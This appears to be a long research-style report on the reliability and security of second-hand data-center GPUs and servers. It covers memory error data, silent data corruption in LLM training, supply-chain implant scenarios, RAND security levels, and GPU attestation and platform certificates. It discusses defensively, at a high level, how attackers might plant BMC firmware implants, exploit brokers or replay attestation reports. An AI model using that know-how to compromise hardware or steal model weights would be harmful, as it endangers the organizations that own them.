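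GPUs of the same model can have very different memory error rates in different clusters. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,693 GPUs, nearly all A100s, in the supercomputers Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter. The rate of uncorrectable memory errors was more than 2,500 times as high on Polaris as on Delta. Much of that difference comes from bursts, in which one faulty GPU logs thousands of errors. Uncorrectable errors occurred on 2 of Delta's 849 GPUs, 35 of Perlmutter's 7,604 and 68 of Polaris's 2,240 (3.0%; the published 0.030% is a misprint). The share of GPUs affected was still about 13 times as high on Polaris as on Delta, so buyers have good reason to ask which cluster a used GPU came from.

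### Why a small rise matters to a large job

Suppose, hypothetically, that 9% of GPUs fail each year and a training run needs a cluster of 1,024. The cluster would have about 92 failures a year (1,024 × 0.09), or one every four days. If used GPUs failed twice as often, a cluster of them would have about 184, or one every two days.

The owner of a single GPU might not notice the difference, because the card would still have about an 82% chance of lasting the year, down from 91%. But a large training run usually stops when any one of its GPUs fails. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance that the run gets through a week without stopping falls from about 17% to 3%.

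Delta's operators needed 2.2 hours on average to return an H100 server to service. At that pace, the hypothetical run would be down for about 8 days a year at the lower failure rate and 17 days at the higher one, plus the time to redo any work since the last checkpoint. A good discount could easily justify the nine extra days of downtime, provided the buyer has spares. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 608 H100s and found that it needed 31 spare GPUs to reach 99.9% availability. A laboratory with no spares might wait days for each replacement.

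The share of time lost to failures rises steeply with the size of the job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that a failure stops only one group. This raised the share of useful time to 80%. A buyer of less reliable hardware could use the same approach, though it takes considerable engineering.

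### Age and early failures

Engineers often describe failure over a product's life as a bathtub curve, in which the rate is high at first as defective parts fail, stays low for years, and then rises as the remaining parts wear out. Delta's errors fit the first two stages. It had a serious GPU error every 0.15 hours during testing, and its A100s had one every 1.4 hours in normal operation. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend after that, but 895 days is shorter than the three to five years that Linda Li gave for most large operators' core servers, so the data end before any late rise would be likely to show.

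*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the testing period. One GPU produced 99% of the most common type of memory error, partly because nobody reset it for 17 days. Leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error raised the average time between errors on a server from 67 to 190 hours. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes similar early trouble on another new cluster with thousands of GPUs. Engineers there cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.1% a day by fixing recurring faults, and they now exclude bad machines before large training runs.

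A used GPU has already been through this early period, which is an advantage over a new one. The advantage is smaller if a refurbisher has moved the GPU to a different server, because that combination of parts and connections has not run before.

Evidence on whether older hardware fails more often is mixed. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found no general effect of age on server failures after allowing for the density of the memory chips. In one configuration, the failure rate rose by 2.8% between the second and third years and by 7.8% between the third and fourth, while in another it fell slightly. Even the larger increase is far below the doubling in the hypothetical example. According to *GATE* (2025), GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted only about 2.8 years on average, but replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer. That suggests a problem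 with the original batch, which a buyer could not have detected from the cards' age.

### How GPU memory repairs itself

GPU memory stores extra check bits with the data, so it can correct a single wrong bit and detect two. A two-bit error is uncorrectable and usually ends the job. The GPU then stops using the faulty part of its memory.

Before the A100's generation, the software driver retired a small block of memory, called a page, after one two-bit error or two single-bit errors at the same address. The card stored the list of retired pages, as NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* explains, so the list moved with the card to a new owner. Each retirement slightly reduced the usable memory, and a card could retire at most 64 pages.

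The A100 and later GPUs have spare rows of cells in every bank, or section, of memory. After similar errors, the GPU marks the faulty row, and at the next reset the hardware redirects all requests for that row to a spare. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, each replacement is permanent, and a GPU can make up to 512 of them.

A GPU can run out of repairs long before it has made 512. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which covers returns, a GPU reports a remapping failure if a memory bank needs a ninth replacement for uncorrectable errors, or if a row that was already replaced fails again. The example GPU in NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* has 640 banks with eight spare rows each, or 5,120 in total. One bad bank could therefore use up its eight spare rows while thousands remain in other banks. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel, if they have one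 left.

Delta's H100s had eight remapping failures in 146 days, while its A100s had none in 895 days. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortage of spare rows, because the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 but the same limit of 512 spare rows. However, the H100s had only 16 successful remappings in that time, so repeated faults in the same rows could also explain some of the failures.

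### What the counters reveal about earlier use

The owner of a GPU can use NVIDIA's standard software to check for remapping failures and see how many banks have all, some or none of their spare rows left. A GPU with a confirmed remapping failure qualifies for return to NVIDIA, but that is little help to a second owner whose warranty ended with the sale. Buyers do best to reject such a card and to ask for a discount on one with several depleted banks.

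A clean record is much weaker evidence. Delta's 448 A100s made 34 replacements in nearly two and a half years, so at least 414 (92%) made none. Most A100s would therefore look the same as new ones on this measure even after years of use, because the counter records damage rather than hours of use.

Counts of corrected errors are harder to interpret. On Perlmutter, 29 of the 344 GPUs with corrected errors also had uncorrectable ones (8.4%), compared with 6 of the other 7,260 (0.08%). But the two kinds of error often occurred on the same day, so corrected errors may give little warning of uncorrectable ones. Most affected GPUs on Delta had errors for only one to three weeks, and Zhu and colleagues advise against concentrating on GPUs with high past counts. An old burst of corrected errors is a reason to retest a card rather than reject it outright.

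Counters can also be wrong. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes an H100 whose counter showed more than 18 quintillion corrected errors in its on-chip memory. The figure is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, which suggests a calculation went below zero. A driver update fixes the problem. Sellers have also deliberately reset the usage logs of drives.

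### Wrong results without an error

Memory check bits do not catch every mistake in a GPU's arithmetic. Silent data corruption often comes from a hidden defect that appears only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), training stresses hardware enough to expose defects that a factory's stress tests would probably miss. The paper also repeats older figures from Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and from Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

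In Meta's more recent job on 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring values among the model's 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. If each server had eight GPUs, those seven were fewer than one in 500 of the servers in the job. At that rate, a buyer of 128 similar servers would have about a one-in-five chance of getting at least one like them.

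Meta's engineers built a tool that runs the same training job with the same data on different servers, after switching off features that make results vary slightly. Healthy servers then produce identical checkpoints, and a server whose checkpoint differs is suspect. A second owner could use this method because it needs no special hardware.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used a similar comparison to measure the damage. A cloud provider gave them 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. In the worst case, the errors in a single training step were 5.1% as large as the correct update to the weights. The loss, the usual measure of training progress, stayed nearly identical on all the servers, but the weights drifted apart. One server's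 model matched its healthy counterpart for 450 steps before it began to drift.

The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further for particular tasks. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as those from healthy servers. On one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got every question in a reading test wrong, while the healthy server's model scored 91%. On others, similar jumps came earlier and the models recovered. The experiment used one server per model, so it doesn't show how much harm a single bad server would do in a cluster of hundreds.

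*TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the largest initial errors are not always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that repeating the latest step after a suspicious update effectively limits the harm, but they tested models of only up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

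None of these studies compares silent corruption in old and new GPUs, but Ma and colleagues confirmed that some of their 15 servers had passed the provider's checks when they entered service and failed only after use in training. A GPU that was healthy when installed may therefore be faulty when it is sold. The provider planned to repair the 15 servers and return them to service, but another owner might sell such machines, perhaps without knowing about the fault.

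### Drives that passed a health check

*Product Circularity* (Hands and van der Hoeven, 2024), a talk for the Circular Drive Initiative, reported that 87% of about 117,000 decommissioned drives were suitable for reuse. The initiative promotes drive reuse, and its grading tool checks running hours, errors, remaining endurance, the drive's self-test and whether the firmware has the manufacturer's signature.

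All the drives came from one company, Interact, which had already erased them. The count may exclude drives too broken to erase, which would make the result look better. The slides don't define "suitable" or report how many of the drives failed after reuse. A grade based on running hours also depends on a usage log that nobody has falsified.

Even if 87% of the drives in such a batch are suitable, a buyer should still have them graded, because a server with eight ungraded drives would have only about a one-in-three chance that all eight were suitable (0.87^8 ≈ 0.33). The 87% figure also does not apply to GPUs, which wear in different ways.

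### What happens between owners

Removal, shipping, storage and repair can damage a GPU. Studies of running fleets don't measure that damage, but they identify faults that handling could plausibly make more common. Delta's A100s lost their internal connection to their servers ten times in 895 days, an error that often comes from a loose fitting or contacts weakened by heating and cooling. Badly installed connectors can also cause NVLink errors. Delta's GPUs stayed in liquid-cooled racks at an average of about 40°C, while a resold GPU may spend weeks in trucks and warehouses before a new technician installs it.

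The first owner's choices about which GPUs to replace and sell can help or hurt the buyer. If the owner replaced defective GPUs early and later sold the whole cluster to make room for newer chips, the used GPUs could be more reliable than new ones. If it sold only the GPUs that its monitoring had flagged, they could be much worse than the fleet averages. A refurbisher could measure the combined effect by tracking each GPU it sells, by serial number, through its first year with the new owner.

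## Threat assessments and official buying guidance

Every used server has some wear, but it contains an implant only if somebody had a reason to install one. The appeal of resale as a way to attack an AI company depends mostly on whether the attacker knows who will buy the machine.

### Why resale is an awkward way to attack

An attacker who alters a server before resale has little control over whether the implant survives or who buys the machine. Even if a suitable buyer gets it, the implant must work in a cluster and network the attacker has never seen.

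Suppose, for illustration, that an altered server has a 50% chance of reaching a buyer whole, a 50% chance of keeping its implant through refurbishment, a 5% chance of going to a buyer worth attacking, and a 20% chance of getting useful data out. Multiplying these gives 0.25%, or one success for every 400 altered servers. If the attacker sells directly to a chosen laboratory, the first and third figures rise to 100%, and the chance of success rises to 10%. Sending many altered servers to the same buyer helps less than it would if their chances were independent, because one round of firmware rewriting could remove every implant.

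Stealing weights also takes time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, noted that some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. At one megabit per second, a rate that might escape notice, copying a terabyte takes about three months. To resist state attackers, RAND recommends measures including hardware that limits all data leaving the protected area to about 5% of the weights' size per year. A complete copy would then take 20 years. But a thief might need only a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which cuts the 20 years to two.

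Sabotage is simpler than stealing model weights because the implant doesn't have to find the weights or send out much data. Eclypsium has shown that malicious BMC firmware can permanently disable a server, and a criminal could threaten to do this unless the owner pays.

Most attackers have easier options than resale. RAND asked experts how likely various methods were to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The experts put the chance of successfully bribing an employee at 60–80% for the best-placed attackers in a category that includes crime syndicates and industrial spies, and at more than 80% for the most capable states. However, when a laboratory closes off the easier routes, its hardware suppliers become a relatively better target, so resale attacks matter most to the buyers with the best defenses.

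### What makes it tempting anyway

A former owner's staff and contractors may have had years of unsupervised access to a machine, compared with the minutes a burglar has. An attacker could also get access cheaply by renting a bare-metal server for what Eclypsium calls a nominal sum, altering its firmware and handing it back. A state that has already developed an implant for a common BMC can put it in one more server at little extra cost. RAND makes this point about state attackers in general, and warns against judging a threat by what the attack would cost to develop from scratch.

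Buyers may not check hardware carefully on delivery. Eclypsium warns that GPU shortages push buyers toward unfamiliar vendors and unofficial resellers, and that buyers under pressure look less closely at provenance. It considers this a particular problem for smaller organizations. One altered server may also endanger the rest. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, a compromise of BMCs and other management systems can spread across a cluster.

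Brokers can remove the attacker's biggest obstacle, which is not knowing who will receive a machine. On marketplaces such as Compute Exchange, where the buyer's request comes first, a broker or supplier may learn the buyer's name, delivery address and plans early enough to alter the machines. Distrust's *Hardware Procurement*, a purchasing procedure for high-security equipment, recommends ordering to a registered mailbox so that the seller doesn't learn the buyer's location. A mailbox is impractical for several hundred servers, but a laboratory could buy through an agent and withhold its name until it has chosen machines by serial number.

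### Three ways an implant could arrive

The first possibility is untargeted seeding, in which an attacker alters many machines and waits to see where they go. This suits criminals who would accept any victim able to pay a ransom, and states that collect access for later use. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of physical and digital implants. The report shows that a state may prepare implants on that scale, but not that any state spreads them through resale.

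A targeted sale is much more dangerous for a valuable laboratory. The attacker could become the supplier, bribe someone who works for it, or set up a brokerage that offers scarce GPUs at a believable price. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought a supplier, the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG, which gave them access to dozens of countries' classified information over several decades. A small brokerage would cost far less. The attacker would still risk exposure if the buyer found the implant, because the seller's name would be on the invoice.

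An implant can also be left over from an earlier intrusion by an attacker who had no plan to exploit the resale. This is probably the most common of the three, because attackers break into BMCs for other reasons and owners routinely sell old servers. Many leftover implants would be harmless because the attackers have lost interest in them. But an attacker whose implant connects from an AI company's network could exploit the access or sell it.

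Rewriting the firmware before first starting the server helps against all three. Hiding the buyer's identity helps only against a targeted sale, and asking how the former owner protected its BMCs helps mainly against leftovers.

Nobody can say with confidence how often states use any of these routes. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is a good reason not to treat the lack of reported cases as strong evidence that states don't use these routes.

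### What the guidance covers

RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The top four have measures for choosing suppliers or hardware:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Buy from reputable, independent providers that have passed a review |
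| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Audit the source code of all hardware and confirm that it is secure |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Develop hardware internally, or buy only what highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies, recommend |

None of these measures distinguishes new hardware from used. A refurbisher with a good reputation could in principle qualify at level 3. Level 3 also requires critical security updates, including firmware updates, on production systems within seven days, so a used server whose owner can't download them would fail that requirement. At level 4, RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap," and this gap includes new ones too.

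RAND's report covers only theft of model weights. It leaves out attacks on a model's integrity or availability, which also concern hardware buyers. RAND describes its levels as informational benchmarks, not a standard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to the techniques behind AI progress. It adds supply-chain assurance at its third level and suggests that resisting the most capable states could require separate supply chains for different parts of the work.

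Others are turning the levels into standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls for reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and begins with facilities, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. A laboratory with that goal would have trouble fitting a hurried purchase from a broker into its plans. A workshop on AI data-center security included talks on standards for levels 3 and 5 (NIST, 2026).

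NIST's general supply chain guidance, SP 800-161, is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022). It is voluntary for companies outside government. An early draft included scenarios close to the second-hand trade, according to Route Fifty's *What you don't know about the IT supply chain can hurt you* (2013). In one, counterfeit telecom parts enter a system after a company discontinues some equipment. In another, somebody accidentally compromises a system while replacing components.

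NIST's newest document on AI data centers is the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It ranks threats to firmware integrity among the most significant and describes the AI hardware supply chain as poorly secured because demand is so intense. Guo and Tomlinson leave a full treatment of the supply chain to a separate project and acknowledge that AI data centers have no established security standards of their own.

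A U.S. public-private task force on technology supply chains called for a federal rule to encourage agencies to buy from original manufacturers, according to Defense Daily's *Task Force Approves Recommendations Of ICT Supply Chain Risk Management Working Groups*. The Pentagon had already introduced a rule for its contractors, DFARS 252.246-7008, in 2016. It required them to buy electronic parts from the original manufacturer or its authorized suppliers when the parts were available there. The rule discouraged used parts without banning them, because a contractor that could not confirm a part was new had to notify the government and take responsibility for inspecting, testing and authenticating it.

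The UK's National Cyber Security Centre's advice on second-hand devices is for consumers. It recommends choosing a model that still gets updates and resetting the device before use. Resetting a server this way would not remove a firmware implant.

### Should sensitive clusters exclude used hardware?

The argument for buying only new hardware from authorized sellers is that testing can miss problems. A buyer finds only what it looks for, and some problems, such as a stolen attestation key, leave no trace. New hardware has no former owners who could have caused them. Manufacturers benefit from such a policy because it eliminates competition from their own old products. Chip providers also take part in the task force developing the level 5 standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Their expertise is valuable, but they have a stake in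 rules about where hardware may come from.

Supporters of refurbished hardware can reply that the real danger is an unknown history. A server that spent four years in one large cloud company's guarded data center and then returned directly to its manufacturer may have a better-documented past than a new one that passed through several distributors. HPE takes this position commercially by selling recertified GPU systems. The argument is convincing only if the documents record what the refurbisher did to each component, and a refurbisher has an interest in approving its own work. Refurbishers tend to emphasize money rather than security. Linda Li, for instance, warns that operators who don't plan for reuse may be left with valuable but idle hardware, as Vincent reports.

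A third view is that buyers should check every machine, regardless of whether it is used. Eclypsium argues that organizations should independently verify all their technology. A NIST guide on checking that computers are genuine likewise covers all laptops and servers an organization acquires. New equipment also carries risks. Crypto AG's customers bought new machines from the manufacturer. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, which leaves them open to supply-chain attacks. Guo and Tomlinson add that many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests. The Seagate fraud also showed that parts sold as new may be used.

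Security vendors benefit most from this third view, since it makes every server a potential sale. In a sales document, Eclypsium tells customers that its scanning satisfies a new US law on buying AI technology.

The third view is right that new hardware needs checking, but a machine's past matters too. A used server has all the risks it had when it left the factory, plus those from its later owners. Suppose one in 10,000 new servers and one in 1,000 used ones had an implant, and a check caught 90% of implants. Among the servers that passed, about one in 100,000 new ones and one in 10,000 used ones would still have an implant. The check would make both groups safer, but the used servers would still be about ten times as likely to have an implant. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the buyer has to protect.

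### How the answer changes with the buyer

A laboratory training frontier models should keep used hardware away from its weights. It is the buyer most likely to attract a targeted sale, and it usually wants the newest chips anyway, so it gives up little by avoiding used ones. It could still use second-hand servers on a separate network for work that involves no sensitive models or data. But a ban on buying used servers achieves little if the laboratory rents bare-metal machines that other customers have controlled, so it should ask cloud providers how they clean firmware between customers.

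Used GPUs may be the only affordable way for a small cloud company to compete. If the company rents out whole servers, even those it bought new become second-hand once the first customer leaves, so it needs a reliable way to rewrite and check firmware between customers. It can use the same process for the used servers it buys. Guo and Tomlinson describe a trust problem in shared data centers, where users, model owners and the operator each need protection from the others. A small cloud company can ease this problem by telling customers which servers are second-hand. If a former owner could have extracted a processor's key, the company should not promise that a trusted execution environment (TEE) will keep its staff out of customers' data.

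A university group that publishes its models has much less to lose from theft. RAND excludes openly released weights from its analysis because securing particular copies no longer has any value. For such a group, breakdowns and silent data corruption are probably bigger concerns than espionage, and a large discount can justify accepting some of both. The group should still reflash the BMC and UEFI firmware and keep the cluster's management network separate, since an intruder could use the cluster to reach the rest of the university's network. Projects that involve medical records or a company's unreleased models need stricter rules. The closest official advice is NIST's guidance for high-performance computing, developed with national laboratories, industry and academic institutions.

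## Tests of cryptographic checks on identity and firmware

A buyer who knows little about a server's past can still collect evidence from the hardware. Some components can sign a statement of their identity and firmware, and some servers carry a signed list of the parts the manufacturer installed. These checks are good at exposing altered firmware in the components they cover, but they do not make a GPU with no paperwork as safe to buy as a new one. NVIDIA advertises its own checks as a way to establish "Absolute Trust" in a customer's GPUs, but its attestation tools do not cover the A100, one of the two GPUs that used-hardware buyers want most.

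### How GPU attestation works

Each GPU that supports attestation has its own private key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier is a program that the buyer runs or an online service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what it checks. The main steps are:

1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
2. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and its measurements. A measurement is a digest of firmware or of settings that affect security.
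3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the GPU's key up to NVIDIA's.
4. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. This request contains a second nonce.
5. It downloads the reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver versions, and checks NVIDIA's signatures on those files too.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values. If they don't match, the attestation fails.

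The nonces protect against replayed reports and answers. Without the first nonce, someone could save a report from a GPU with genuine firmware, alter the firmware, and replay the report to every later owner. The second nonce protects against someone replaying an answer from before NVIDIA revoked a certificate.

A pass is strong evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with firmware published by NVIDIA has just signed the report. It doesn't prove that this GPU is in the buyer's server, since TEE.fail showed that a report from another computer's GPU can pass the checks. A buyer can guard against this by testing the server on a bench, with no network connection except to the verifier. Each report also contains the GPU's unique identifier, which the buyer can compare with the one in a report the seller saved before shipping.

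Attestation does not cover all the software that controls the GPU. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its start-up firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not of the driver. This matters little to the buyer of a used GPU, who will install a new driver anyway. The controller on the board that carries the GPUs is a bigger gap, because the GPU's report does not cover the controller's own firmware.

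The report also contains no information about wear or earlier owners, so a GPU that has used up most of its spare memory rows can pass as easily as a new one.

### Which GPUs support it

According to NVIDIA, measured start-up and the on-chip root of trust that GPU attestation relies on began with Hopper, the H100's generation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also says that NVIDIA introduced confidential computing (running workloads inside a TEE) with Hopper.

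*GPU Claims* seems to contradict this, because one of its checks accepts a GPU from either Hopper or Ampere, the A100's generation. A late-2024 reply in another forum discussion, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, offers an explanation. It describes the Ampere version as more of a proof of concept and attestation as "effectively just Hopper" at that point. The A100 does authenticate its own firmware at startup, as NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have done since the V100, but its buyer has to rely on that internal check without a signed report to confirm the result.

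An H100 supports attestation only in a suitable server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that confidential computing requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. NVIDIA also requires the GPU to be attached to a protected virtual machine. If a refurbisher has put H100s in a chassis with an older processor, the buyer may have to move them to another server to attest them. A buyer with no other use for confidential computing can turn it on for the test and off afterward.

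Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, uses the same process for a single GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Buyers who prefer a verifier from another company can use Intel's. Intel (2026) lists the H100 and the B200 as supported.

NVIDIA also sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that can attest GPUs outside confidential mode. This would be more convenient for most owners, but NVIDIA limits attestation through the service to Blackwell and newer GPUs. The service monitors H100s without attesting them. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* state that the service now supports the A100 too, which a buyer could easily mistake for attestation support.

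| Component | Does NVIDIA support attestation? |
|---|---|
| A100 | No, apart from an early proof of concept |
| H100 | Yes, in confidential mode with a suitable processor |
| B200 | Yes, with or without confidential mode |
| ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards | Yes |
| BlueField-3 network card | Yes |
| BMC and switches in a GB200 switch tray | Yes |
| BMC in another company's server | Depends on the server maker |

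### Network cards, switches and BMCs

A GPU's report does not cover the network card next to it, so the buyer has to check each card separately. NVIDIA lists the models in the table and its NVLink6 switch chip as supporting attestation. The older ConnectX-6, which many A100 servers use, is not on the list.

NVIDIA publishes its reference values online for anyone to download. A wiki page from the IETF, the organization that develops internet standards, examines one file for the ConnectX-7. The file's name gives an exact part number and firmware release, so a buyer with a less common version of the card may not find a match. The file contains five reference values, one of which NVIDIA does not document for this card. The entries also do not identify the product they belong to, which makes it harder to build one tool that checks a mixed batch of used cards. However, the certificate for NVIDIA's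 signature on the file is valid until the end of 2039, long after most such cards will have been resold.

Switches and BMCs have the most complete coverage in NVIDIA's recent rack-sized systems. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the switch tray of one such system, the GB200. Separate root-of-trust chips measure the firmware of the BMC, the UEFI, the NVLink switches and a programmable logic chip. Each component has two flash stores for its firmware, and the root of trust covers both. A TPM measures the software that starts the tray's operating system, along with some UEFI settings.

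The BMC collects the reports from the root-of-trust chips and passes them to the verifier. An altered BMC could not forge the chips' signatures, but it might replay old reports if it also chose the nonce. One of NVIDIA's commands makes the nonce optional and lets the BMC generate it, so a buyer testing a used tray should always supply a new nonce.

Few of these trays are likely to be on the used market yet. In an older server, BMC attestation depends on the server maker, and Binarly's tests showed that even a board with a root of trust may not check all of the BMC's firmware. Most buyers of A100 servers will therefore have to read the BMC's flash chip with external equipment.

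### Genuine GPUs that fail

A GPU can fail attestation because of a repair. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA handles faults in the HBM3 memory by permanently turning off the faulty channel, one of the sections that carry data between the memory and the GPU. The repair sets fuses during the diagnostic tests that precede a return to NVIDIA. The GPU still works normally afterward, but its measurements change. Five driver releases, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, do not recognize the change and may report a mismatch. NVIDIA recommends updating to 550.127.05 or later.

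Used GPUs have had more time to develop such faults, so their buyers are more likely to see these failures. A seller might also cite NVIDIA's note to explain away a real problem. The buyer can check this explanation by updating the driver and repeating the test, and should reject any GPU that still fails without a documented reason.

The old drivers could help a buyer learn about a GPU's past. If a GPU fails with release 550.90.12 but passes with 550.127.05, it has probably had a memory channel turned off. A buyer who tests only with the new driver would see a pass and might never learn of the repair.

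Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* reports another known mismatch, which Google and NVIDIA were working to fix. False alarms like these are a security problem if technicians start to ignore failures because of them. Before testing a large batch, the buyer should list the known causes of false alarms, then set aside every GPU that fails for any other reason.

### Platform certificates

Attestation covers one component at a time, so it will not reveal a swap of one genuine part for another. A platform certificate can reveal the swap because it lists the parts the server had when it left the factory. The manufacturer signs the list and links it to the server's TPM, which holds a unique key. If someone copies the certificate to another server, the check fails because that server has a different TPM.

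Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) demonstrated these certificates in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST SP 1800-34). They used a Dell PowerEdge R650 server, an HPE ProLiant DL360, a server built on an Intel board, and several laptops. Seagate provided three 18-terabyte Exos drives, which the team connected to the Intel server. The equipment list includes no data-center GPUs.

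Dell's checking tool reads the certificate from the server's BMC and confirms that Dell signed it. It then sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the server's private key can answer. If the BMC passes, the tool takes an inventory of the server and reports any listed part that is missing or different. The tool needs no network connection, so a buyer can run it before connecting a used server to anything.

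The team also introduced changes to see whether its tools would detect them:

| Change | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted the parts list of another computer | Intel's verification system | The check failed, as it should |
| Substituted another computer's platform certificate | Intel's verification system | The check failed, as it should |
| Changed the virtual hardware to imitate a swapped part | Virtual machine | The monitoring system detected it |
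| Removed the cover | HP laptop | The laptop locked itself |
| Updated the system firmware | Laptops | Eclypsium's scanner recorded the change |

These results show that the tools detect a mismatch when parts report their details accurately. The team simulated the part swaps, and Diamond and colleagues say the work was not a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. The tools identify many parts by manufacturer, model and serial number, so a counterfeit that reports the original part's details might pass.

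The Seagate drives gave better evidence of identity because each signed a challenge with its own key. They also signed digests of their firmware. The team compared these digests with values it had received privately, because it had no published values to use. Even this check would probably not have caught the used Exos drives that sellers passed off as new, since most were genuine Seagate drives.

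### When a refurbisher replaces parts

A server with a new memory module no longer matches its original certificate, even if the refurbisher did everything properly. The NIST project tried several remedies. One is a delta certificate, which records a change and refers to the original. The server's owner usually issues delta certificates, and a series of them can document years of repairs. With Intel's system, an administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel issues new documents. Dell sends its own technicians, who use special tools to create a new list for Dell to sign.

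A delta certificate is only as reliable as the company that signed it, because a dishonest refurbisher could sign one for a counterfeit part. The signature would still identify who vouched for the part, which would help the buyer in a dispute. Dell's method gives better assurance, but an independent refurbisher may not be able to get Dell's technicians to visit, or the visit may cost more than the repair is worth.

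Many used servers will therefore arrive with an outdated certificate or none at all. If there is a certificate, the buyer can ask the refurbisher for a list of replaced parts and compare it with the mismatches the tool reports. If eight new memory modules appear on both lists, that is a good sign, but a network card that appears only in the tool's results needs an explanation. If the refurbisher has replaced the main board, the certificate may be useless, because the BMC that holds its key may have been removed with the old board.

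### Who controls the firmware after a sale

Some large operators want their servers to run only firmware they have signed. They can enforce this by burning their public key into a chip's fuses, but a later buyer then cannot install firmware without the original operator's signature. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* treats ownership as the authority to initialize and update a device's firmware, so a company that buys a used server may not own it in that sense.

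The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, has published a specification for transferring this authority. In 2021, the OCP draft *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery) still left the section on reuse as a "TODO", along with the question of where to get trusted reference values.

The specification by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA lets a device's owner install a key for checking firmware, in addition to any check by the manufacturer. The owner can lock this key in place with a second key. Before selling the device, the owner removes the lock with the second key and then turns off the power. The device returns to its default of relying on the manufacturer's keys, and the buyer can install a new key without contacting the previous owner.

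In its default state, the device accepts a key from whoever installs one first, which is convenient when equipment passes through brokers but creates a risk in transit. Hillier and Zhang acknowledge that an attacker who intercepts the hardware could lock it with their own key, which might make it unusable or let the attacker install their own firmware. They rely on attestation to reveal which keys are present, and on the manufacturer to unlock the device during a repair. However, they also allow manufacturers to let an owner disable the manufacturer's ability to unlock it, which could leave a buyer with a device that nobody can unlock.

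A transfer also resets the minimum firmware version to the manufacturer's baseline. If the first owner had blocked an old version that had a security hole, the device may accept that version again. The buyer should update the firmware and set a new minimum immediately.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* sets a stricter rule for an open-source root-of-trust chip, requiring the chip's maker or current owner to endorse the new owner's keys. This stops someone who steals the chip in transit from taking control of it, but a buyer who gets the chip through several brokers may have trouble finding the current owner.

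CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* argues that the OCP method removes the trade-off between security and reuse. The alliance promotes Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that is adopting the method. Its argument is reasonable for resale without burned-in keys, but the specification excludes physical attacks, which a former owner or repair shop has the physical access to carry out. Most servers now reaching the used market were also probably built too early to support the method.

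### Can verification replace provenance?

Buyers can verify some components with almost no knowledge of their history. For example, once a technician has rewritten a BMC's flash chip with external equipment, the buyer no longer needs to know what earlier owners stored on it. Other components are harder to verify without knowing their history.

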